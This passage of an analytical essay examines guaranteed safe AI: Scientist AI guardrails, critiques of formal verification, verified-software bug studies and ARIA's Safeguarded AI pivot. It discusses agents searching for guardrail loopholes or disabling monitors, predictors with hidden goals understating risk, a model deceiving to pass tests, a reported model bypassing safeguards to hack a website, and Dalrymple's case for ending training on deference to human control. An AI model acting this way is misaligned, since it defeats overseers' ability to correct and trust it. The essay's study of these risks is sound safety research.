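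Evidence for such a small *e* is hard to collect. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a safety driver intervening, which suggests a failure rate below one per million miles. This evidence is fairly weak, because a vehicle with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without an intervention. The rate could also change if other drivers became more aggressive around autonomous vehicles. Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that conditions will shift, because powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

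Approved actions accumulate risk in the same way. If a guardrail approves 10,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of harm, the chance that none causes harm is about 1 in 22,000. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable answers can combine into an unacceptable risk. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but in their safety case they have to assume that the whole deployment stays within its limit.

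### When the truth is not on the list

Both theorems depend on realizability, the assumption that the true account of the world is among the hypotheses. An example in the appendix to the 2024 paper shows what can happen without it. Someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly, but the predictor considers only the possibilities that it lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time (the paper allows any such mirrored pair).

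When heads get 10 ahead of tails, the odds favour the 70% coin by about 4,800 to 1, and when tails get 10 ahead, they favour the 30% coin by as much. A fair coin produces leads of this size in both directions again and again, so the predictor never converges and keeps shifting nearly all its probability from one wrong coin to the other. If heads means harm and tails are 10 ahead, a guardrail with α at 0.01 considers only the 30% coin and estimates the risk of harm at 30%, when it is really 50%.

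The cautious bound can still hold when the true hypothesis is omitted. If the guardrail admits both coins, it reports a 70% risk, which is at least as high as the true risk. The bound holds as long as one admitted hypothesis assigns the proposed action at least as much risk as the true hypothesis does. But no theorem in the 2024 paper guarantees that the guardrail will admit such a hypothesis when the true one is missing.

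In reply, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues use a very large class of hypotheses. Their predictor can express causal models in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code of any length. They argue that this covers every known scientific model, relying on the thesis that a program can carry out any procedure precise enough to follow mechanically. A class this large makes realizability more plausible in principle, but a real system can examine only a tiny fraction of it. AI would also have to write most of the hypotheses the system examines.

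A complete hypothesis about the world may also be too large to compute with, so Bengio, Cohen and colleagues hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations. People reason this way when they ask what might go wrong with a plan without modelling everything else. These bounds would no longer require one hypothesis to be right about the whole world, but the paper leaves finding them as an open problem.

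### New situations and unknown unknowns

Even with realizability, the data may not reveal a danger. Two hypotheses that agree about everything observed so far keep their initial relative weights, even if they disagree completely about a new action. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that has learned mainly in one corridor and finds a promising shortcut. The robot has never seen the forklifts that use the shortcut, so its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe. One advantage of keeping many models is that a predictor with a second model that includes forklifts could still block the move.

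A method called safe policy improvement already works somewhat like this. It keeps every model consistent with the data and changes the robot's behaviour only if the change is an improvement under all of them. According to Delgrange, the method needs a lot of data and does not scale to general environments.

The 2024 paper applies the same idea to tampering. Suppose the predictor learns about harm from a monitoring system. The system may record harm correctly, or "harm" may just mean whatever the system records, and no data can distinguish these two hypotheses while the monitoring works. With a small enough α, the guardrail includes both. If tampering also counts as harmful under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt to disable the monitor, even though nobody has tried it before.

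Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give a further reason to expect predictions to hold in new situations. They require every causal mechanism that operates in the future to have also operated in the past, as the laws of physics do. The predictor can then apply what it has learned about a mechanism to future events. This requirement is reasonable for physics, but people rarely predict social effects from physics. If a new AI is far more persuasive than any human, a model of how people respond to argument may have no close precedent to draw on. The 2026 paper leaves open whether the available data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards.

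Imprecise probability is a way to handle hazards that nobody has thought to list. It gives each event a range of probabilities, taken from a set of distributions, instead of a single number. The mathematical definition of guaranteed safe AI permits this, since its world models can return several distributions over what happens next. A cautious guardrail would use the highest probability of harm in the range.

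Suppose the reactor's engineers set aside 1% of their belief for hypotheses they haven't thought of. They don't know what those hypotheses would predict, so they allow any chance of harm from 0 to 1. The average over the three known hypotheses was about 0.51%, so the new range runs from 0.99 × 0.51%, or about 0.50%, to one percentage point higher, or about 1.5%. The width of the range shows how much of the estimate rests on ignorance, which a single average doesn't show.

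But if the engineers treat every action the same way, every action has an upper estimate of at least 1%, so any lower threshold blocks them all. To avoid this, they must say which actions the unknown hazards could affect, and by how much. For the water tank, they might allow for an unexplained inflow of up to 1 centimetre a minute. That would cover light rain and a leaking valve, even if nobody had thought of either, but not the jammed sensor. Imprecise probability can therefore protect against unlisted causes of a listed kind of disturbance, but the engineers still have to guess how much belief to set aside for a completely different kind of surprise.

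### A neural network has to do the estimating

The theorems apply to exact posterior probabilities, which nobody can calculate for hypotheses about the whole world. Bengio's groups plan to train a neural network to estimate these probabilities. The network must generalize to new questions, which brings back a version of the capability generalization problem. Its ability to recognize danger may not keep up with the agent's ability to create it.

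Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that a fixed prior and dataset determine an exact posterior probability for every question. Training can push the network towards those probabilities even on unlabelled questions, for instance by penalizing estimates that contradict one another. In their view, this turns a generalization problem into an optimization problem, so more computing power should bring the network closer to the exact posterior without new data.

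The proofs assume, rather than show, that the network's estimates converge to the exact posterior on the questions it receives in use. Under that assumption, they show only that dangerous overconfidence, such as reporting a risk below 0.5% when the exact posterior is above 1%, becomes rare. An agent that searches for these rare errors may still find one easily. If one proposal in a million causes such an error, an agent that tries a million unrelated proposals has about a 63% chance of finding one. The 2024 paper raises but does not answer the question of how to stop the agent from learning such loopholes.

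Part of the 2026 reply is to leave a margin. If people know the network's error is at most 0.2 percentage points, they can enforce a limit of 1% by approving only actions it rates below 0.8%. The network can also withhold an answer when it is uncertain, or spend longer on it by generating possible explanations, estimating how probable each is and averaging the results. These measures would help with ordinary errors, but the margin depends on knowing how wrong the network can be on questions unlike those used to measure its error.

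### Whether the predictor stays free of goals

A predictor with goals could be even more dangerous than an inaccurate one, because it could deliberately understate the risk of actions that served those goals. The 2026 safety case is mainly about this danger. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) traces unwanted goals to how developers train current models, first to imitate human writing and then, through rewards, to give answers that people approve of. Scientist AI would change both stages of this training.

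For the first part, the training data would distinguish facts from claims. The predictor would learn that a certain person wrote "the Earth is flat" on a certain date, rather than learning to continue the sentence. To explain why people write what they do, it would have to infer separately whether the claim is true. It would likewise treat expressions of ambition or fear as evidence about the people who wrote them, not as examples to imitate.

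For the second part, training would never reward the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call this consequence invariance. Suppose a published forecast of a bank's failure would cause a run on the bank, while a forecast of its survival would calm depositors, so either forecast could be self-fulfilling. A predictor rewarded for accuracy after publication might learn to choose the forecast whose result was easier to predict. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of past data, and separate code with inspectable rules would choose between self-fulfilling forecasts.

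Removing the reward doesn't prove that goals cannot arise by accident. For this, the 2026 safety case offers a bound:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here a predictor is dangerous if it would raise the risk of a specified harm, as judged by the exact posterior, above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error on the training objective, among randomly initialized predictors. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share at any level of error. After training, the dangerous share at each level is therefore at most *C* × *R*, so the overall share is too.

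The argument therefore depends on *C* and *R* being small. For *R*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues point out that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, where the predictor must misjudge 100 messages to each user. If each misjudgement had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.

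A hidden goal would remove this independence, since one goal could produce all 10,000 misjudgements. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that training contains no signal favouring such a goal and penalizes false estimates of risk, so they expect *C* to be small. Soares's argument suggests that *C* could be large if the habits of thought that make a system good at prediction also tend to make it pursue goals. Training for accuracy could then favour dangerous predictors without ever rewarding a consequence. The theorem doesn't settle whether *C* is small, because it assumes a limit on *C*.

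According to the safety case, nobody can directly calculate either number in practice. It proposes training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not establish it. The paper also doesn't fully solve the problem of extracting a network's knowledge. The predictor would have to explain its estimates in sentences that people can inspect, and training would penalize explanations that don't support those estimates, but its weights could still contain beliefs that it cannot put into words.

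The bound also leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that Bengio thinks even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and that LawZero has appointed a prominent board because of this risk. A larger omission is the agent. LawZero wants to use the predictor as a guardrail for other companies' most capable systems, but its safety case covers only the predictor. The combined system would still contain an untrusted agent, and LawZero describes the safety of such combinations as a subject of its current research.

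## The case that proof only moves the problem

Sceptics accept that a valid proof stays valid whoever wrote it, but they object that anyone who relies on it must then worry about everything else in the trusted base. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, makes this charge in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In his view, guaranteed safe AI has taken the safety problem and "just moved it around a bit" rather than solving it. Its supporters now have to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather they did threat modelling directly, by listing what could go wrong and arguing why each item would or wouldn't happen.

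Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels of description: the desired property, the specification, the implementation and reality. For the water tank, these are a dry floor, the 100-centimetre limit, the control program and the actual tank. The proof shows only that the program satisfies the limit.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that neural networks are far too large for existing verification tools, and that tools which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact can reach irrelevant conclusions. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, for instance, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0. These are good objections to proofs about a network's weights, but they don't affect designs that check only the network's actions or the artefacts it produces. He still wants formal verification to be one of several approaches.

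### Adding up the risk

The charge can be made exact by giving each possible fault a probability:

P(harm) ≤ *b* + *s* + *m* + *c*

- *b* is the proved bound, the highest chance of harm if everything outside the proof is right.
- *s* is the chance that the specification is wrong.
- *m* is the chance that the world model is wrong.
- *c* is the chance that the checker or the enforcement fails.

Harm can occur when at least one of the last three things has gone wrong, which has a probability of at most *s* + *m* + *c*, whether or not the faults are independent. The probability that harm occurs when none of them has gone wrong is at most *b*.

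Suppose engineers prove a bound of one in a billion, but there is a 2% chance that the specification is wrong, a 3% chance that the model is wrong and a 1% chance that the checker or enforcement fails. The total risk is then about 6%. Tightening the bound to one in a trillion would not visibly change it, but halving the chance that the model is wrong would reduce it to about 4.5%.

The 6% is a ceiling, and the real risk may be lower because some model errors do no harm and the faults may tend to occur together. The proof may also still be useful at 6%, since people who rely on trained values instead face the chance that those values fail to generalize. Someone who puts that chance at 30% and expects failure to be disastrous should welcome a ceiling of 6%, while someone who puts it at 1% has much less reason to. Moving the problem is worthwhile if the new risks are smaller than the old one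 and stay smaller as AI improves.

A more capable AI is more likely to find the other faults, though it doesn't raise *b*. If there is a 3% chance that the model contains a dangerous error, and a weak AI has a 1% chance of finding such an error, the risk is 0.03%. For an AI that searches thoroughly, the risk approaches 3%. The ceiling is correct in both cases, but years of safe operation with weak systems would have made the danger look much smaller than it was.

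People will also give a more capable AI larger tasks, so the specification and model will have to cover more of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this point. They cite Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A measurable stand-in for harm may work well in normal situations but fail when a strong planner optimizes against it, so they say a specification may need to be highly accurate.

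The checker can stay the same for every AI, so the part of *c* most likely to grow is the chance that enforcement fails.

### Dickson's five limits

In 2024 Andrew Dickson listed five limits on what formal verification can do for AI safety. He was writing about the strong, near-term guarantees against major threats proposed by Tegmark and Omohundro and by Dalrymple and colleagues.

His first point is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and at best describe the physical world approximately and for short periods. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that bugs in the Perseverance Mars lander's software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only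 from about 50% to about 40%.

Second, the most worrying threats are too complex to model. Dickson applies this to proofs that a DNA sequence is harmless, which Hatfield-Dodds also thinks are far out of reach. Dickson also applies it to chatbots that spread misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context. The chatbot's developers can't know who will use an answer or how, so they don't know which minds to model.

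Third, even a perfect model needs data about the starting state of the system it describes. Dickson's example is a brain map that Google researchers finished in 2024. It covers about one-millionth of a human brain and takes up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone can't show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from data and allow for the uncertainty.

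Fourth, Dickson expects AI to help with proving but doubts it will help enough with models and specifications before the danger arrives. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on the underlying science, so he thinks adding human-level AI systems may not transform it. If the work requires superintelligence, the help comes too late. This limit is a forecast about AI, so progress since 2024 could undermine it more than the others.

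Finally, outsiders can check the logic of a proof about a physical machine, but to rely on it they must also know that the actual machine matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring. A chatbot's users can't inspect the computer that runs it. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues argued that proof certificates would let parties cooperate with minimal trust. That holds for the proof, but the match between proof and machine is part of *c*. Tegmark and Omohundro want tamper-evident hardware for this purpose, but they still listed it as an unsolved problem.

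The second and third limits are less general than they look, because many guarantees don't need a detailed simulation. The tank's proof covers every pattern of water use, so it doesn't require predicting people's behaviour or scanning their brains. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way. But the method works only if the system is safe whatever people do. If a verifier had to allow for anything a chatbot's readers might do, it would have to reject nearly every answer, because someone could use almost any answer to cause harm.

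### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro replied to Dickson, agreeing with most of his specific points but not his conclusion. He argued that AI was about to greatly reduce the work of formal mathematics. Researchers were already writing parts of chemical physics in Lean, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, and he cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026. Reducing that work lowers *b* and makes proofs available for more systems. But Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proving. Omohundro's reply answers his objection only if AI also improves the models and specifications, because a theorem prover can't check whether its assumptions are true.

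On physics, Omohundro relied on the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that known laws account for everything in ordinary human experience. These laws hold at energies up to at least 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than 10. Critics replied that nobody can calculate most everyday events from those laws, so engineers use approximations fitted to experiments. Omohundro pointed out that a proof doesn't need to simulate every event. For example, a mass on an ideal spring of stiffness *k* keeps the same total energy *E*, so it can never move further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting point. With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the limit is 10 centimetres.

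This shows that long-term guarantees about physical systems are possible, but not that a similar shortcut exists for a crowd, an economy or a disease, and Omohundro didn't offer one.

Omohundro's main answer was that engineers should design systems to be verifiable. No method can decide whether every possible program is safe, but engineers only need to verify the programs they choose to build. This answer is sound for software and machines that people control, such as the quadcopter's rebuilt software. It doesn't help with the people and ecosystems that a verified system affects, since nobody designed those for verification. It also doesn't help with older technology, and he expected the transition away from it to be dangerous.

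A supporter of proof-carrying code raised a related difficulty in the same exchange. Proving that a program resists attack means proving something about that program, but proving that it won't harm other systems can require knowing their flaws. For example, a program might send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an undiscovered bug in someone else's database. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of that database that includes the bug.

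Omohundro also defended current engineering rules, which produce long-lasting bridges. A proof that a design follows the rules would let anyone confirm its compliance without trusting an expert. One critic objected that the rules work because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and search for a weakness the rules don't cover. Omohundro agreed that today's practices probably wouldn't withstand powerful AI, and said this was why people need proofs covering every action open to a specified class of adversaries. He is right that testing can't cover every such action. But people still have to specify the class correctly, and leaving out a real adversary is a model error.

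### Outputs that people cannot check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a stronger claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that people can't safely use an untrusted AI for a "pivotal" act by checking its output first. Such an act would change the world enough to stop anyone else from building a disastrous AI. People can't perform one today, so the AI's plan must use knowledge they lack, and they can't trace all the plan's effects. If they could, he argues, the AI would be much weaker than humans in that field.

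Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could examine every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on laws of physics they haven't discovered.

Yudkowsky's argument against human inspection doesn't apply to every output that has a machine-checked proof. A plan can be new to people because it is an undiscovered consequence of laws they already know, or because it depends on laws or facts they don't know. In the first case, people can rely on the proof however hard the plan was to find, because nobody has to follow the reasoning.

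The argument does apply to plans that depend on unknown laws. Suppose the thirteenth-century buyers of a cooling machine had a proof checker and a complete statement of their own physics. They couldn't prove that the machine would cool a room, so they would reject a useful device. If it could also leak a poisonous gas that their physics didn't include, they might prove it safe anyway. The AI could tell them the missing laws, and they could test some of them by experiment, but their trust would then depend on the experiments as well as the proof.

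Yudkowsky's example of a poorly understood system is the human mind, and he concludes that containment can work only for relatively weak AI, because human operators are not secure. So his claim is most convincing for outputs that affect people's beliefs and choices, and least convincing for a program or device whose effects depend on well-tested science. He hasn't ruled out that such a program or device could matter enough.

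### Bugs in verified software

Verified software provides some evidence about where the remaining faults lie. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers cooperate over a network, for example to keep copies of the same records. Each of the three had a machine-checked proof, but the researchers still found 16 bugs. Their categories correspond roughly to the terms of the risk sum:

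| Where the bugs were | Term | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The proved protocols | *b* | 0 |
| Specifications | *s* | 2 |
| The layer linking verified code to its surroundings | *m* | 11 |
| Verification tools | *c* | 3 |

Most of the 11 bugs in the linking layer came from false assumptions about networks, disks or memory. Verdi's server was written on the assumption that one read from the network would return a client's whole request, so it crashed when only part of the request arrived. Another bug let a client hide extra commands inside a single request. In a third case, code generated from a verified function ran out of memory when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof didn't cover memory use.

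The specification bugs didn't make the existing servers misbehave, but they would have let faulty versions pass verification. To demonstrate one, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests. A repeated request could then take effect twice, yet the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they knew their specification didn't rule this out and that their definition of correctness didn't require it to. Users who expected that protection would still have been wrong about what the proof guaranteed.

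Two of the tool bugs could make IronFleet's verification framework accept an incorrect program, and an untrusted AI could exploit that kind of fault. The researchers did not look for bugs in the core verifiers, the operating systems or the hardware, so their count may understate *c*.

The same study is also good evidence for verification. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for errors in the proved protocols and found none, although mature unverified systems have many. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts of the three systems and no bugs in its linking layer. Most of the faults were in a few hundred lines of code at the edges of the proofs, and a testing toolkit aimed at those lines could detect 13 of the 16. However, three research prototypes are a small sample.

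CompCert, the verified compiler that Regehr tested, gives a more favourable result. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes the full three-year study, in which every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. But by early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only one in which the researchers could no longer find a mistranslation, according to a passage quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019).

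CompCert shows that moving a problem can make it much smaller. The early faults were outside the proof, where people could find and repair them. But a compiler is a favourable case. Its specification is that the translated program must do what the original did, and the processor it targets has a published instruction set. The study also tested CompCert with random programs, whereas an AI searching for a flaw would choose its programs more carefully.

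### Every strategy rests on assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the complaint that the world may be too complex to model. They call it "fully general" because any strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and they add that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only proofs depend on assumptions, since Hatfield-Dodds's threat modelling also depends on what the modellers think could go wrong.

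Stating assumptions lets regulators challenge them, and lets engineers monitor them while the system runs and switch to a backup if one fails. But stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true, and people can state only the assumptions they notice. Verdi's developers had a formal proof and still overlooked the possibility that a request might arrive in pieces.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough to model. But an AI can do great harm if it understands the world well enough for one plan to work, whereas a guarantee needs a model that covers every plan the AI might try. The AI's knowledge may also be spread across its weights in a form that nobody can turn into an auditable model.

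Their last argument is that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it any other way. That may be true of a guarantee, but people often trust others without one. A patient trusts a surgeon to deal sensibly with whatever she finds during an operation, including things no one thought to mention beforehand. If an AI's trained values generalize, they could likewise lead it to act sensibly in situations that its world model leaves out.

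## The revised case: proof tools used alongside trained alignment

David Dalrymple now expects trained values to provide much of the safety he once wanted proofs to provide. Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme he designed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began as an attempt to show that people could and should deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". It now builds proof tools for a world in which companies release powerful AI without one.

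### The gatekeeper plan

In *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), ARIA described a gatekeeper AI that would assess the risks of other AI agents and keep them within agreed limits for a given job, such as balancing an electricity grid. The gatekeeper would rely on scientific world models and proofs, and ARIA wanted guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The Next Web (2024) reported that ARIA planned to demonstrate the idea in one field by the end of the programme.

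ARIA also hoped that if the demonstration proved a gatekeeper valuable in a safety-critical industry, governments and companies might agree to deploy powerful AI only with one. The plan needed that agreement because a gatekeeper offers no protection against an AI that someone else runs without one. At the time, Dalrymple and colleagues were arguing that the approach was necessary and that the main alternatives were inadequate.

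ARIA divided the work into three parts. Mathematicians would create a language for world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organization would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. Other teams would apply the results, and nine had funding by April 2025 (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). One of these teams wanted to use AI to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. Grid operators had avoided that kind of AI because nobody could guarantee its safety.

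### How the programme changed its aim

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview on the agency's website. He said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund. He told colleagues that he would more likely than not reject every applicant, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

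ARIA then changed the programme's applications, which it had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than an ordinary chatbot. The agency said on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Safer access is much less useful when people can also get high-risk AI openly. ARIA let the existing teams finish, dropped the next round of funding for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

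Dalrymple then became the programme's technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, succeeded him as director. In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reported that the £18 million had gone to tooling. She judged that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become "less likely", and made society's resilience the goal instead. Under the new plan, many AI agents would produce proofs far larger than any human team could write, a small checker would accept or reject them, and people would concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

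Cybersecurity comes first because software suits this method unusually well. In a £20 million call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA argued that a remote attacker must find an input that makes a program do something its designers did not intend. If engineers can specify the acceptable behaviours and prove that the program stays within them, no such input exists. The argument does not cover attacks that deceive employees, compromise suppliers or exploit the physical properties of a chip. The attacks it covers account for 30 to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, by the estimates ARIA uses.

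The money funds three to six "blue teams" and one independent red team, working in eight-week cycles. The blue teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the red team attacks it for a week, and the blue teams spend the last week studying the results and choosing their next target. ARIA says it wants the red team because a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may omit real attacks, which is much the same complaint the sceptics make.

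There is a real need for proof tools. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

The programme has few practical results so far. ARIA funded 22 theory projects and asked them for a single definition of the new languages. Dalrymple said in July 2026 that the definition would be hundreds of pages long and appear in September, and that useful tools would follow at the end of 2027, when the programme closes. The team studying pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The first cybersecurity projects were due to start on 1 September, but late in the year ARIA still said it would name the winners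 "in the coming months".

### Why Dalrymple gave up on coordination

In his July interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said that everything he did from 2022 to 2025 rested on the premise that he would develop a safe method of using AI, and international coordination would then make everyone with enough computing power follow it or an equivalent. He no longer thinks that coordination is feasible, though he still thinks containment would work for the tasks that suit it, which he puts at 5 to 12% of GDP.

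One reason is that in 2022 he estimated the method would take five to ten years, and he now thinks it would already have to be ready. Another is China's effort to make its own advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML. Even if the effort fails, China's leaders have grounds to expect success, so they have less reason to accept a slowdown.

Dalrymple's main reason is that people have become less afraid of AI itself. A government that puts the risk from its own AI at 5%, and the risk that a rival will secretly break a pact at 20%, has a reason to race if it fears both outcomes equally. If it put the risk from its own AI at 50%, it would prefer the pact. Dalrymple thinks coordination would be easy if everyone put the risk of catastrophe at 50% or more. But he thinks estimates have fallen since about 2024 because ordinary alignment training seems to be going well. He considers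 a narrower agreement feasible, in which the United States and China both keep the most dangerous capabilities from the public while continuing to compete.

The first version of guaranteed safe AI became politically unworkable partly because people came to trust trained values. If that trust is a mistake, they have given up the method that was supposed to work without trusting trained values.

Dalrymple says a "big warning shot" could still change this if it were different from misuse. People might then conclude that there was a sharp left turn after all and shut the technology down. He thinks this is unlikely. The warning would also have to come while people could still act on it, and Soares expects a system that has made the turn to deceive them.

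### A coalition of aligned AIs

Dalrymple now assumes that there will be rogue AIs and many more aligned ones. He wants the aligned AIs to form a coalition that keeps the rogue ones from causing a catastrophe. He says that good AIs are all good in the same way, while rogue AIs are rogue in different ways. The good ones should therefore find it easier to cooperate, provided they can prove things to each other.

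If one AI offers another a program that filters network traffic, the second can check the attached proof and install the program without knowing the first one's goals. Dalrymple expects the coalition to use this method to produce verified operating systems for phones and computers as a public service. The coalition would fund itself by selling business software. Its members would be agents working for the many companies that buy AI, rather than the few that make it, and those companies would join because membership was profitable.

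He wants somewhere between 5 and 31 centres of power in its governing council, so that one bad member cannot take over but the council can still agree on changes to its rules. The range comes from an analysis he did several years ago, never wrote up and no longer remembers in detail. He admits that he has "a bit of a gap" in explaining how the coalition would start. His best guess is that many people will try similar things and one of these attempts will catch on.

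A larger gap is that the proofs cover artefacts but not motives. An AI can prove that its program rejects malformed messages, but it can't similarly prove that it cares about people, because nobody has a formal specification of caring or a way to verify that a large network meets one. The members would still have to rely on each other's trained values when they admitted newcomers, agreed on specifications or voted.

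Rogue AIs could use proofs too. ARIA intends to release its toolkit as open source, and a proof certificate is most useful to parties who don't trust each other. Two rogue AIs with different aims could use certificates to make a deal that neither could cheat on. Dalrymple may be right that rogue AIs will have less in common than the good AIs, but with better proof tools they need less in common to cooperate.

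### Why he expects trained values to hold

In 2022, Dalrymple put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 70% and 80%. He now puts it below 5%. Roughly one percentage point of that is for the possibility that he is wrong about AI values, and the rest covers dangers such as an engineered disease or a military first strike.

Dalrymple's earlier pessimism owed a lot to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games and beat the version that had learned from them. This suggested that an AI could become extremely capable without learning anything from humans. But today's language models start by learning from human writing. Dalrymple also cites experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code would then praise Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of a single scale, and that training that strengthens one virtue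 therefore tends to strengthen the others.

On this view, training on human writing gives a model a slight inclination towards good, and later training can strengthen it if a sophisticated judge assesses the model's behaviour. Rewarding a model only for passing tests weakens that inclination, because deception is sometimes the easiest way to pass. Dalrymple thinks this is what went wrong with OpenAI's o3, which he calls a pathological liar. He expects companies to correct such mistakes because misaligned products don't sell.

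If so, errors in a model's values do get feedback from the world, contrary to the Goodfire AI essay. But customers can only reject a product they have seen, so the market could not have prevented an incident reported by The Straits Times, in which an OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. The insecure-code experiments also support a more pessimistic reading, in which one narrow flaw in training can damage a model's values in general.

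Dalrymple says it is easy to train wisdom into a model by adding humanity's best texts on the subject partway through training. OpenAI's experiment used different texts, documents about well-behaved AIs, but its weak results should lower confidence that training on the right texts is enough.

Dalrymple also has a philosophical reason. He is a moral realist, meaning he thinks there are facts about what is good that do not depend on anyone's opinion. He argues that cooperation and honesty are part of the best strategy for any agent, so a sufficiently intelligent system will discover them, much as mathematicians in ancient China and Babylon both discovered how to solve quadratic equations. He calls this his main disagreement with Yudkowsky, who thinks an AI could have almost any goal and expects ruthless optimizers to defeat a gentler coalition.

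Even if moral realism is true, an AI might know what is good and still not care. Dalrymple also needs to show that cooperating benefits even a very powerful AI. That is plausible among rivals of similar strength, but much less so for an AI that could take what it wanted from everyone else.

Talking to the models finally convinced him. He has questioned each new generation to see whether it was becoming wise, and thought none was until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4 in 2025. He thinks two later Opus models were steps backwards, but that the newer Fable 5 is back on track. He says this evidence is too personal to transfer, and warns listeners against fully adopting his view just because he is confident.

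His theory implies that a model's misalignment will be visible, as o3's was, but he makes an exception for a sharp left turn, which he says would be "a completely different story". His evidence from current models therefore doesn't address the capability generalization problem as Soares formulated it.

### What the revised version depends on

The first version let people use an AI's work without knowing anything about its values. In Dalrymple's revised version, proofs help aligned AIs, so they are useful only if enough AIs are aligned. This version therefore depends on trained values generalizing, which the first version was designed to avoid.

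He would increase that dependence. He thinks current models already judge what they should and shouldn't do better than the average person, so he wants developers to stop training them to defer to human control. Such models could refuse to take part in atrocities if their values held, but they would no longer have a trained habit of accepting correction as a backup if those values failed.

ARIA's plan depends less on trained values. Its call for proposals says that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", which is true of any single proof that the checker accepts. But Ammann concedes that how much useful help people can get from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. She lists as open questions how well alignment methods will generalize across substantial advances in capability, and whether to assume that leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". So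 ARIA, which first planned to make the capability generalization problem irrelevant, now treats it as a risk to monitor.

The two approaches may interfere with each other. In November 2025 Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would use ARIA's toolkit to train their next models, because a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. By July 2026 he was urging them not to train models on automatically checked rewards, since this could corrupt the models' values. He said rewards from a strict proof checker might still be acceptable, but worried that more capable models would learn to prove subtly wrong statements.

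### When some AIs fail, and when most do

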